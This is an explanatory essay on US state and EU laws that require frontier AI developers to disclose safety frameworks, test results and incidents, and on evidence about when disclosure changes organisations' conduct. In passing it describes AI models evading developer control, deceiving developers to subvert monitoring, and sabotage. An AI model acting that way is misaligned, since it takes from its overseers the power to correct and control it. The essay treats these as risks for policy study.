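# How mandated safety disclosure can change what frontier AI developers do

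## What must frontier AI developers disclose, and to whom?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require these companies to disclose how they manage severe risks, what their tests found and which serious incidents occurred. By "severe", legislators meant extreme risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

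A *safety framework* is a developer's document stating how it assesses severe risks and which safeguards it will apply at each level of risk. It covers all of the company's frontier models and stays in place across releases. A *transparency report* covers a single model, and the developer must publish it by the time it releases that model. Developers often meet this duty with a *system card*, their report on a model's tests and safeguards. *Critical safety incident* is the legal term for the serious events that a developer must report to the state, and it covers a narrower class of events than the name suggests.

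Developers were publishing frameworks before any law required it. In *SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that this had become an industry practice among major developers, but that not all of them were reporting consistently or fully enough. Brookings, in *What is California's AI safety law*, calls the law an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability.

### Whom California's law covers

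California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It is the only one of the three state laws that has been in force for a year.

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a *large* frontier developer, and most of the important duties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and refrain from misleading the public about severe risk, but they face no fine for failing to do so because the section on penalties covers only large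 developers.

The statute defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form and from lawful activity of the federal government. Losses in share value do not count as property damage.

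### What California developers must publish

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework on its website. The framework must address ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become catastrophic, the mitigations that follow, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the response to critical safety incidents. It must also explain how the developer reviews risk before using a model extensively in-house, and how it handles the risk that a model in internal use gets around the company's oversight.

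SB 53 lets each developer set the thresholds in its own framework. The law sets no maximum level of risk and lists no required safeguards, so a fairly lax framework could satisfy it. But once the framework exists, the developer must follow it, and failing to do so is itself a violation. This is the main thing SB 53 adds to the earlier voluntary practice, under which a company that broke a promise in its framework risked little more than embarrassment.

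The developer may also change the commitments in its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company can therefore lawfully weaken a commitment as long as it discloses the change and gives a reason, and the public may not learn of the change until weeks after it happened.

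Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic information such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. The statute does not prescribe the length of these summaries. It also does not require a developer to hire an outside evaluator for a given model, so a large developer can comply by reporting that none took part.

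To "deploy" a model means to make it available to third parties for use, modification or the like, excluding access that is mainly for development or evaluation. So a model that the company uses only in-house triggers no transparency report, however capable it is.

Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can without defeating its purpose, and keep the unredacted text for five years. No official has to approve a redaction beforehand.

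SB 53 also bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their framework. A blog post or an interview could fall under the ban, because its wording is not limited to the required documents. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

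### What California developers must tell officials

The rest of the information goes to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. A large developer sends the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal* use of its models. It does this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates in writing. The office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

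Then there are the incident reports. Under SB 53 four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

1. "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" belonging to a frontier model, if this "results in death or bodily injury";
2. any "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
3. any "loss of control of a frontier model", if it ends up "causing death or bodily injury";
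4. a model which "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and does so "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Read slowly, this leaves out a good deal that most people would call a serious incident. If thieves copied the weights of a leading model and nobody was hurt, item 1 would not apply. If a model escaped control and destroyed a company's files, item 3 would not apply either, because files are not bodies. Item 2 presumably needs harm on the scale of the catastrophic risk definition, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion, though the text leaves some room to argue about that. Only item 4 can catch a near miss, and it has several conditions: the model has to have deceived its developer, outside a test meant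 to provoke deception, in a way that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. In the first instance it is the developer who judges whether all that is true. (The whistleblower chapter of the same law has a wider version of item 1, which includes property damage. The duty to report incidents uses the narrow one.)

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to whichever authority fits the case, such as the police. The report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, describe it plainly, and state whether it arose from internal use. Members of the public can also file reports. The office that receives the reports must review those from developers and may review those from the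 public.

SB 53 exempts incident reports and developers' summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models from the California Public Records Act, on the ground that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From 1 January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

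A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is far less.

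### How New York, Illinois and the European Union differ

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws and describes a common core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York and Illinois copied, almost word for word, California's thresholds, its definition of catastrophic risk and its four-part definition of a critical safety incident.

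New York's governor signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewritten law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred, so a company cannot extend the deadline by putting off its conclusion. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

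New York also creates an office for this purpose within its Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers. These developers must register with the office and, if privately held, name every owner of 5 percent or more. The registration portal is already open, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The office can write rules, including new reporting or publication requirements, whereas in California an agency can only recommend that the Legislature update the definitions (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). However, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

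Illinois went furthest in checking developers' compliance. Its governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to mandate independent third-party safety audits. Each year a large developer must hire an auditor that has no other financial ties to it and whose fee does not depend on the result. The auditor has access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The audit covers the part of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements; the duty to report incidents within 72 hours is in a separate part.

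The Illinois act takes effect at the beginning of 2027, and large developers must file a disclosure statement from that day, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit begin on 1 January 2028. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* has both the New York and Illinois regimes starting at the beginning of 2027, which is wrong for those two Illinois duties.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates conduct as well as disclosure. It sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations. Since 2 August 2025, providers of such models have had to assess and mitigate those risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Signatories send their safety framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. They publish summaries only where necessary to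 assess or mitigate systemic risk. First reports of serious incidents are due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Act lets the Commission impose fines from 2 August 2026, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Whether federal law will displace the state laws

An executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. Several states narrowed or dropped legislation in response, but the order did not stop California, New York or Illinois, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. There was still no comprehensive federal statute at the start of December 2026, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

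The bill to watch is the FRONTIER Act, which a House Republican and a House Democrat introduced in July 2026. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding their own substantive duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum and let more protective state laws stand. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

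In anticipation of a federal law, California, New York and Illinois all let developers meet certain state duties by complying with equivalent federal standards, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. In California and New York, this applies to incident reporting. Illinois allows it for the whole act, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits.

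### Who sees what

| Information | Who receives it | Public? | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anyone, on the developer's website | Yes, with redactions | California since January 2026; New York from 1 January 2027; Illinois from 1 January 2028 |
| Change to the framework, with reasons | Anyone | Yes, with redactions | Within 30 days of a material change |
| Transparency report | Anyone | Yes, with redactions | At or before the model's release |
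| Summary of risk from internal use | State office or agency | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incident report | State office or agency; in Illinois also the attorney general | No | Within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York, Illinois) |
| Warning of imminent danger to life | Police or another fitting authority | No duty to publish | Within 24 hours |
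| Officials' annual report on incidents | Legislature and governor | Anonymized and aggregated | From January 2027 (California), 2028 (New York), 2029 (Illinois) |
| Independent audit report | Anyone; also the agency and attorney general | Yes, with redactions | Yearly from 2028, Illinois only |
| Registration and ownership details | State office or agency | New York publishes a list of registered developers | From 1 January 2027 (New York, Illinois) |
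| EU framework and model report | The Commission's AI Office | Summaries, where necessary | Model report by the time of release |

Under the state laws, a developer's promises and an outline of what it found before release are public, so customers, insurers, journalists, rival companies and the developer's own staff can read them. Information about what went wrong after release, and about the risks the company runs with models it has not released, goes first to a small number of officials. A journalist can compare a system card with the framework to look for a broken promise, but cannot check either document against the incident record, because state law keeps incident reports confidential and the annual digest will not name companies.

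That confidentiality binds only the state. SB 53 does not stop a company from publishing an account of its own incident. California's office and attorney general may also send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering trade secrets and security. The internal-use summaries are the most restricted, because California's list of what officials may share does not mention them and the annual report does not cover them. Under the RAISE Act, however, New York's office may share these summaries with other government bodies too.

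## By what steps could disclosure change a company's conduct?

Publishing a document can make a model safer only if somebody responds to it or the company expects that somebody will. Economists have mostly studied one kind of response, in which investors or buyers learn something about a company and then change what they pay for its shares or products.

### How prices could reward safety

Sellers usually know more about their products than buyers do. If car buyers can't tell a safe car from a dangerous one, they will pay the same for both, and the maker of the safe car earns nothing extra for making it safer. Disclosure lets buyers tell the cars apart, so the safer one can sell for more. Shares work in much the same way. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) presents a simple model of a securities market in which good news about future returns raises a share's price and bad news lowers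 it.

Milgrom and another economist, Sanford Grossman, also argued that sellers would disclose without any law. Economists call the process *unravelling*. Suppose five sellers have goods worth $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20. Buyers know these values but not which seller has which good, so if no one discloses, they pay the average, $60. The seller of the $100 good can get more by proving its worth. The average value of the undisclosed goods then drops to $50, which gives the seller of the $80 good a reason to disclose too. That lowers the average to $40, the seller of the $60 good discloses, and so on until only the seller of the $20 good is silent. By then buyers correctly treat silence as a sign that a good is worth little.

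If this always worked, laws like SB 53 would be redundant. In practice many sellers stay silent, and Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list the assumptions that the argument needs:

- quality varies along a single, well-defined dimension;
- sellers know their own quality, and buyers do not;
- disclosure costs nothing;
- competing sellers do not act strategically toward one another;
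- buyers will pay something for any improvement in quality;
- buyers all want the same thing;
- buyers draw the right conclusion from silence;
- everyone knows how quality varies across the market.

Milgrom's version also requires that sellers cannot lie and that buyers can detect when a seller is holding something back.

### Why this fits frontier AI poorly

When SB 53 took effect in January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares, so there was no daily share price to reflect what investors thought of their disclosures. Google and Meta were publicly traded, but their share prices depended on much besides the safety of their AI models.

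A bigger problem is that a frontier model can hurt people who neither bought it nor invested in its developer. A diner who picks a dirty restaurant bears the risk of falling ill. But a company that buys a frontier model to write software bears almost none of the risk that a stranger will use the same model to build a biological weapon, so it has little reason to pay extra for better safeguards against that. Investors are in a similar position, because they cannot lose more than they put in, however many people a catastrophe kills. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, value an AI investment as its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty, and they acknowledge that the expected return leaves out harm to outsiders unless someone deliberately adds it. They still hope that insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence will bring more of the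 risk into prices. That seems plausible for failures that damage the customer's own business, but much less plausible for a pandemic.

The disclosures are also hard to compare. Each developer sets its own thresholds and largely chooses its own tests, so two developers can both report "low risk" and mean different things. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) lists the lack of agreed metrics as one reason to look for another policy tool. It adds that a ban may be better where companies' uneven responses to disclosure would leave the public exposed to an unacceptable hazard, such as mercury in food. Catastrophic AI risk is arguably another such hazard.

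Developers don't fully know how dangerous their own models are, so a gap in a report may reflect ignorance rather than bad news. Readers can also take in only part of a system card that runs to more than a hundred pages. In Milgrom's analysis of a buyer who can absorb only a few facts, the seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer, knowing this, assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. Real people are less suspicious than this buyer. *Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014) cites research on films that studios release without showing them to critics first. This is usually a bad sign, yet those films initially do better than films that critics have already panned.

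### The action cycle

Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) studied eight American disclosure systems in *The Political Economy of Transparency* and described an *action cycle*. A law produces new information, users take it in and act on it, and the company notices their action and responds. In this broader account, users can respond in ways other than paying a different price.

Suppose a developer publishes a transparency report while a bank is choosing an AI supplier. For the report to change the developer's conduct, the bank's purchasing staff must come across it before they choose, understand it, and care about what they read. The bank must then act on it, for example by signing with a rival or demanding an extra safeguard. Finally, the developer must notice the bank's response, work out that safety was the reason, and decide that a change is worthwhile.

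The company then has to recognize people's reactions and respond to them. Fung and colleagues point out that companies can respond only to signals they can distinguish from noise, and a lost customer doesn't always explain why it left. Responding can also take years. Carmakers, for example, need three or four years to redesign a car that buyers have rejected. An AI developer can publish a transparency report as late as the day it releases a model, after training it, so readers' reactions may affect only the safeguards around that model or the design of the next one.

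On this account, disclosure works when it enters the routine decisions of both users and companies. Users need information they value and understand, in a format and at a time and place that fit how they already make choices. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window meets all these conditions, while a long technical document on a developer's website meets almost none of them for an ordinary customer. It might meet them for a safety researcher who reads such documents for work.

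Fung and colleagues also distinguish between disclosure that has an effect and disclosure that is effective. If shoppers use nutrition labels to pick biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels have changed behaviour without reducing heart disease. If frontier developers respond to SB 53 by writing longer reports about the same practices, the law will have had an effect without achieving what its sponsors wanted.

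### Routes that need no price

The most direct route is legal sanction. SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own safety framework, so the attorney general can hold the company to what it has published. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a comparison of case studies in the *California Law Review*, found that environmental disclosure rules often failed to change behaviour and that rules backed by legal mechanisms showed the most promise. But Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* argues that a $1 million penalty may be trivial for companies of this size. It also notes that injured people cannot sue under the act and must rely on an attorney general with hundreds of other priorities.

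A company may also care about its reputation even when it loses no customers, because reputation affects whom it can hire and how legislators treat it. Loewenstein and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cynthia Estlund, who observes that leading firms work hard to advertise their good conduct. In her view, mandatory disclosure makes it harder for them to improve their image without improving what they do.

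Professional pride works inside the company. The engineers who write a system card know that their peers will read it, and they may not want to put their names to a feeble test. But disclosure can also ease consciences. In one experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people imagined advising someone who had to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar, with a bonus for the adviser if the guess was too high. They thought it less unethical to exaggerate when the other person knew about the bonus. By the same logic, staff who have published a risk might feel that they have given fair warning and can go ahead. (It is a long way from jelly beans to frontier AI, so this is only a possibility.)

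Once every developer has to publish safety information, staff can compare their company with its peers. If one developer reports a test for sabotage by its model and another doesn't, someone at the second company will probably have to explain why. The comparison can also encourage a careful developer to test less, since it may notice that a rival skipped an expensive test and suffered nothing for it.

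Companies can also learn from the testing that disclosure requires, even if no outsider reads the results. To report a result, a company has to run the test, which may reveal a fault that nobody had looked for. But Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work in which a duty to disclose leads sellers to gather less information. For example, a drug company that must publish every finding on side effects might run fewer studies of them. SB 53 could have a similar effect, because it requires large developers to summarize their risk assessments but gives them considerable freedom to decide how thorough those assessments are.

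Finally, a company may change its conduct because it knows that publication is coming (the anticipatory effect). American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first public figures came out, according to Fung and colleagues. For AI this could be the most valuable route, since fixing a problem before release protects people whom a later fix would reach too late. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which companies change their products even though customers barely react to the disclosure. They call it the *telltale heart effect*, after Edgar Allan Poe's story of a murderer who confesses because he imagines that the police can hear his victim's heart. They suspect that managers overestimate how closely people are looking, and they question whether the effect will last once managers find out.

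### What unsafe conduct costs the company

A simple formula brings most of these routes together. Let C be the cost that a developer can expect if it does something unsafe that its disclosures would reveal:

C = the sum, over all audiences, of (r × p × a × L)

For each audience, r is the chance that it reads the disclosure, p the chance that it recognises the problem if it reads, a the chance that it acts if it recognises the problem, and L the cost that its action imposes on the developer. A company that cared only about money would take the unsafe course whenever doing so saved it more than C.

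Suppose a developer could save $20 million by breaching its framework and cutting short its safety work on a new model. A single fine of $1 million would not deter it, even if the fine were certain. The table adds other audiences for the disclosure, and all its numbers are invented.

| Audience | Reads | Recognises | Acts | Cost imposed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | 90% | 40% | 50% | $1 million | $0.18 million |
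| Business customers | 30% | 20% | 25% | $400 million | $6 million |
| Insurers | 50% | 30% | 40% | $50 million | $3 million |
| Journalists and watchdogs | 90% | 50% | 80% | $10 million | $3.6 million |
| Employees | 80% | 60% | 25% | $60 million | $7.2 million |
| Legislators | 40% | 25% | 10% | $300 million | $3 million |
| Total | | | | | $22.98 million |

On these numbers, the fine contributes less than 1 percent of the total, and the state would have to raise it to about $111 million for it to deter the developer by itself. All the audiences together just barely deter the developer. If customers were half as likely to recognise the problem, the total would fall to $19.98 million, slightly less than the saving. Because the formula multiplies the chances, an audience that could impose an enormous cost adds nothing to the total if it never reads the disclosure, or reads it and doesn't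 recognise the problem.

The table unrealistically treats the audiences as independent. Journalists and watchdogs have a 36 percent chance of reading the disclosure, spotting the problem and publishing a story (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8). If such a story raises the chance that customers learn of the problem and understand it from 6 percent to 48 percent, their overall chance, averaged over the cases with and without a story, is about 21 percent. The customers' expected cost then rises from $6 million to $21.1 million, and the total rises to $38.1 million.

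Without the journalists and watchdogs, the total drops to $19.4 million, and cutting corners is profitable again. Although they imposed only $3.6 million of cost themselves, removing them cuts the total by $18.7 million, because most of their influence came from alerting customers. An intermediary can therefore have a large effect without any power to punish.

The developer's decision depends on its managers' *estimate* of these chances, which is why disclosure can have an anticipatory effect. Managers who think that everyone is watching will behave as if r were high, at least until they learn otherwise from experience. The formula leaves out professional pride and learning, which can affect the company's conduct whether or not an outsider reacts. It also assumes that the disclosure is honest enough for a careful reader to find the problem.

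### The case that mandated disclosure usually fails

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider would probably object that r and p are actually close to zero. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they argued that lawmakers keep requiring disclosure because it sounds sensible and costs them little, while the people it should help do not read it, understand it, or use it. Disclosures are often too long, and there are too many of them. They spent 12 pages listing American examples, including a rule that California funeral operators must tell customers there is no evidence that a sealed casket preserves human remains. They also worried that disclosure crowds out regulation that would work better.

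Sceptics of disclosure have plenty of evidence. Loewenstein and colleagues, who themselves favour disclosure, cite one study in which fewer than 3 percent of consumers read websites' privacy policies, and another in which 75 percent thought that having a policy meant a site protected their privacy. A review of some 400 articles on product warnings found no measurable effect on users' behaviour.

But this evidence is mostly about ordinary consumers. *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, a reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, argues that disclosures with different aims need different tests of success. A disclosure meant to help each reader choose well fails when most people ignore it, but one meant to make companies improve over time may need only a few attentive readers. SB 53 fits the second aim better, because nobody expects the typical chatbot user to study a safety framework. American rules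 on workplace chemicals are a precedent. According to research that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, those rules seem to have influenced employers more than workers, and to have mattered more where a union could interpret the information. Much of the critique also doesn't apply to the anticipatory effect, since a company may change its conduct even if readers do nothing.

Expert readers don't guarantee that disclosure will work, though. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sophisticated institutional investors bought risky products despite extensive disclosures. Some of the bodies that receive AI disclosures may also lack the expertise to evaluate them. In *Is this the Ceiling or the Beginning?*, Nebhnani quotes David Evan Harris of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, who thinks that whether SB 53 works will depend on whether state offices are equipped to evaluate the reports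 they receive.

### Three gaps between disclosure and its purpose

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, examined laws that make developers describe their training data, and found three gaps between what such laws are meant to achieve and what they do achieve. The same gaps apply fairly well to safety disclosure, though that is not the paper's subject.

The *specification gap* is the difference between a law's goal and the information it requires. A person who wants to know whether a model was trained on their personal data would need to query the training set, but the laws require only general descriptions, which don't show whether that person's data was included. Similarly, SB 53 is meant to reduce catastrophic risk, but a developer can comply with a summary too brief for an outsider to judge whether the testing was good. In the formula, this lowers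 p for every audience.

The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what the law requires companies to disclose and what they truthfully disclose. Shen and colleagues use nutrition labels as a warning. In 1994 American food regulators sampled products at random and found that 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet the regulators later stopped such sampling. California's law on training data, AB 2013, names no agency to enforce it, and the penalties that probably apply are at most $2,500 per violation. A developer may even find it rational to break that law, because full disclosure could help copyright holders sue. SB 53, by contrast, names the attorney general as its enforcer and allows much larger penalties, but it doesn't require any outside check that a safety claim is true. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which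 the governor had requested, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with independent verification alongside disclosure. Among the state laws, only the Illinois one requires such verification, in the form of an audit.

The *impact gap* remains even if the information is adequate and true. People may not understand it, or companies may comply in ways that defeat the purpose. After the United States made sesame labelling compulsory, more foods listed sesame as an ingredient, because over-reporting carried less risk of a penalty than missing a trace of it. A cautious developer could likewise list every conceivable danger without helping readers tell which ones to worry about. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend a standard format, and disclosures that journalists, academics and nonprofits can analyse on the public's behalf. They also point out that consumers can put pressure on a company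 only if they have an alternative to switch to. If every leading developer runs the same risk, even a customer who understands all the system cards can't switch to a safer one.

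## Has disclosure worked elsewhere without a share price?

Non-profit hospitals and town water suppliers have no shares for investors to sell, and the people who depend on them often can't easily go elsewhere. If disclosure improves their conduct, market pricing cannot be the reason. (The better-known cases of mine safety, toxic releases and greenhouse gas reporting are harder to interpret, because many of the companies were publicly traded.)

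It is hard to know what would have happened without disclosure. Tap water might get cleaner after a disclosure law only because treatment equipment improved in the same years. The most useful studies therefore compare organizations that disclosure affected with similar ones that it affected less or not at all. Five lines of research do this, on hospitals, heart surgeons, water suppliers, workplace safety and fracking. Some employers and drilling companies have share prices, but there is evidence that people other than investors drove the change in those two cases.

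### Reputation and professional pride

In autumn 2001 an employers' cooperative around Madison, Wisconsin, published *QualityCounts*, a report on the safety of 24 local hospitals. It rated each hospital's deaths and complications as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected, after adjusting for how ill the patients were, and listed the best hospitals first and the worst last. The report went out with the Madison newspaper, and employers mailed it to their workers' homes.

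Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, built an experiment around this report. They randomly split Wisconsin's other 98 general hospitals into two groups. They gave hospitals in one group confidential reports on their own performance and gave the other group no report. About nine months later, they asked managers in all three groups what they were doing to improve care.

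| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement activities in obstetrics, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Improvement activities in cardiac care, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Hospitals with poor obstetric scores that were working to reduce haemorrhage after delivery | 88% | 27% | 9% |

The last row is the most striking, because managers believed haemorrhage was a major cause of the poor obstetric scores. Hospitals in the private group knew as much about their own obstetric results as those in the public group, but far fewer acted. The three groups were doing much the same things in areas the report didn't cover. Publicity seems to have led hospitals to focus on what the public could see.

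More effort doesn't guarantee better safety, so *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) returned to the hospitals' records two years after the public report. Of the eight publicly reported hospitals with poor obstetric scores, only one still had a poor score. Two-thirds of the poor scorers in the private-report group still had poor scores, as did a slightly smaller share in the group with no report. The comparison matters because unusually bad scores tend to improve by chance, which should have helped all three groups.

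The experiment has some weaknesses. The researchers did not choose the 24 public hospitals at random, and the employers' cooperative may already have made them more attentive to quality. Eight hospitals is a small number. When the researchers also adjusted for hospital size and differences in score variance, the private group improved about as much as the public one. A single large hospital in the public group, whose rating had fallen, caused this result. When the researchers left it out, the public group again improved more than the private one.

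Patients do not seem to have driven the improvement by switching hospitals. Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital discharges and found no shift away from badly rated hospitals or towards good ones. Only 4 percent of the consumers who had come across the report used it to choose or recommend a hospital in the first months. But just after publication, 63 percent of those who had come across it could name a poorly rated hospital, compared with 40 percent of respondents before publication. Managers in the public group likewise expected the report to affect their hospital's image but not its market share.

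So the pressure probably came from the local public, through the hospitals' reputations. Hospitals had practical reasons to protect their reputations, since they relied on donations and needed to recruit doctors and nurses. But Wisconsin is an unusual place to test whether patients will switch hospitals. More than 85 percent of doctors in the area practised only at the hospital their group was tied to, so a patient who wanted a different hospital usually had to find a different doctor too. Elsewhere, patients might have put more pressure on hospitals by switching.

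The hospitals also expected a second public report within about two years, though the cooperative never published one. Their situation resembles the telltale heart effect, in which managers improve because they think somebody will check.

Hospital managers may care what the public thinks, but doctors also have their own standards. *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (Kolstad, 2013) tried to measure how much those standards matter, using Pennsylvania's public report cards on heart bypass surgeons. A surgeon with a bad score has a financial reason to improve, because patients may go to someone else, but may also hate being worse than other surgeons.

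To separate professional pride from profit, Kolstad estimated how much each surgeon's income depended on patients' reactions and how much new information the report card gave the surgeon. Two surgeons might both stand to lose the same number of patients, though one already knew her results were below average and the other had thought his were good. If surgeons cared only about money, both would respond equally. Any extra improvement by the surprised surgeon is a sign of professional pride. Kolstad found that the response to new information was about four times as large as the response to profit.

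That ratio depends on his model of how patients choose surgeons and on his estimate of what the surgeons already believed. Surgeons can also improve their scores by avoiding risky patients rather than by providing better care. "Pride" here probably covers more than a private wish to do well, because the scores were public and a surgeon's colleagues could see them.

This may help explain why private reports had less effect in Wisconsin. If surgeons improved only because they learned how they had performed, confidential reports should work nearly as well as public ones. But the Wisconsin reports went to hospitals, where many people share responsibility for a bad score, while the Pennsylvania report cards named individuals. Professionals may also care most about a bad score when their peers know about it. Neither study establishes why the private reports had less effect.

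### Customers who cannot leave

Most American water suppliers are public bodies or non-profits, and essentially all are monopolies. A household that dislikes its tap water can move to another town or buy bottled water. Moving is expensive, and buying bottled water barely reduces the supplier's sales, because people drink only a tiny fraction of the water they pay for.

In 1996 Congress required these suppliers to send or make available to their customers a yearly report listing contaminants and any violations of federal drinking water standards. The first reports covered 1998. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to every household, while smaller ones could publicize it less directly.

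*The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003, comparing changes in violations at those that had to mail reports and those that didn't. Before the rule, a large supplier in Massachusetts had violated the standards about once every two years. Mailing reduced total violations by 30 to 44 percent. In a later summary, Bennear and Olmstead put the fall in the more serious health violations at 40 to 57 percent.

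Bennear and Olmstead thought political pressure was the most likely explanation. Customers who read about bad water could complain to local officials, and suppliers might clean up their water in advance to avoid those complaints. Bennear and Olmstead doubted that suppliers had learned anything from the reports, because suppliers already had to monitor their water and report violations to the state.

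Fifteen years later they had changed their minds in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023), which extended the research to 46,900 suppliers across the country. The researchers matched suppliers just above or well above each rule's size limit with similar suppliers below it, and compared the change in violations after 1998. Requiring suppliers with more than 500 customers to publish a report in a local newspaper cut their health violations by about 33 percent, equivalent to a drop from about 12 violations a year to about 8 for every 100 suppliers. The reduction lasted for at least the four years the researchers could observe.

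Mailing the report had seemed important in Massachusetts, but it had no reliable additional effect nationally. Suppliers did not respond more in richer or Democratic-voting counties, and education made no consistent difference. If angry customers had been the main cause, we would expect the response to vary with how willing and able people were to complain. Baker and colleagues therefore now think the most likely explanation is that suppliers, who already knew violations had occurred, learned how to prevent them and improved their procedures.

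This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers had no data on what suppliers actually changed, and they knew the characteristics of each county but not of each supplier's customers. Fear of embarrassment would also fit the results. A manager who dreads printing "we violated the bacteria standard" in the local paper may fix the treatment plant regardless of how rich the neighbours are or whether they read the paper. Ordinary customers would have found the reports hard to use, judging by more recent ones. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *Poor accessibility of water utilities' consumer confidence reports* describes a review of 268 reports, which found that suppliers of all sizes communicated risk poorly. The reports may have mattered most to the suppliers' own managers.

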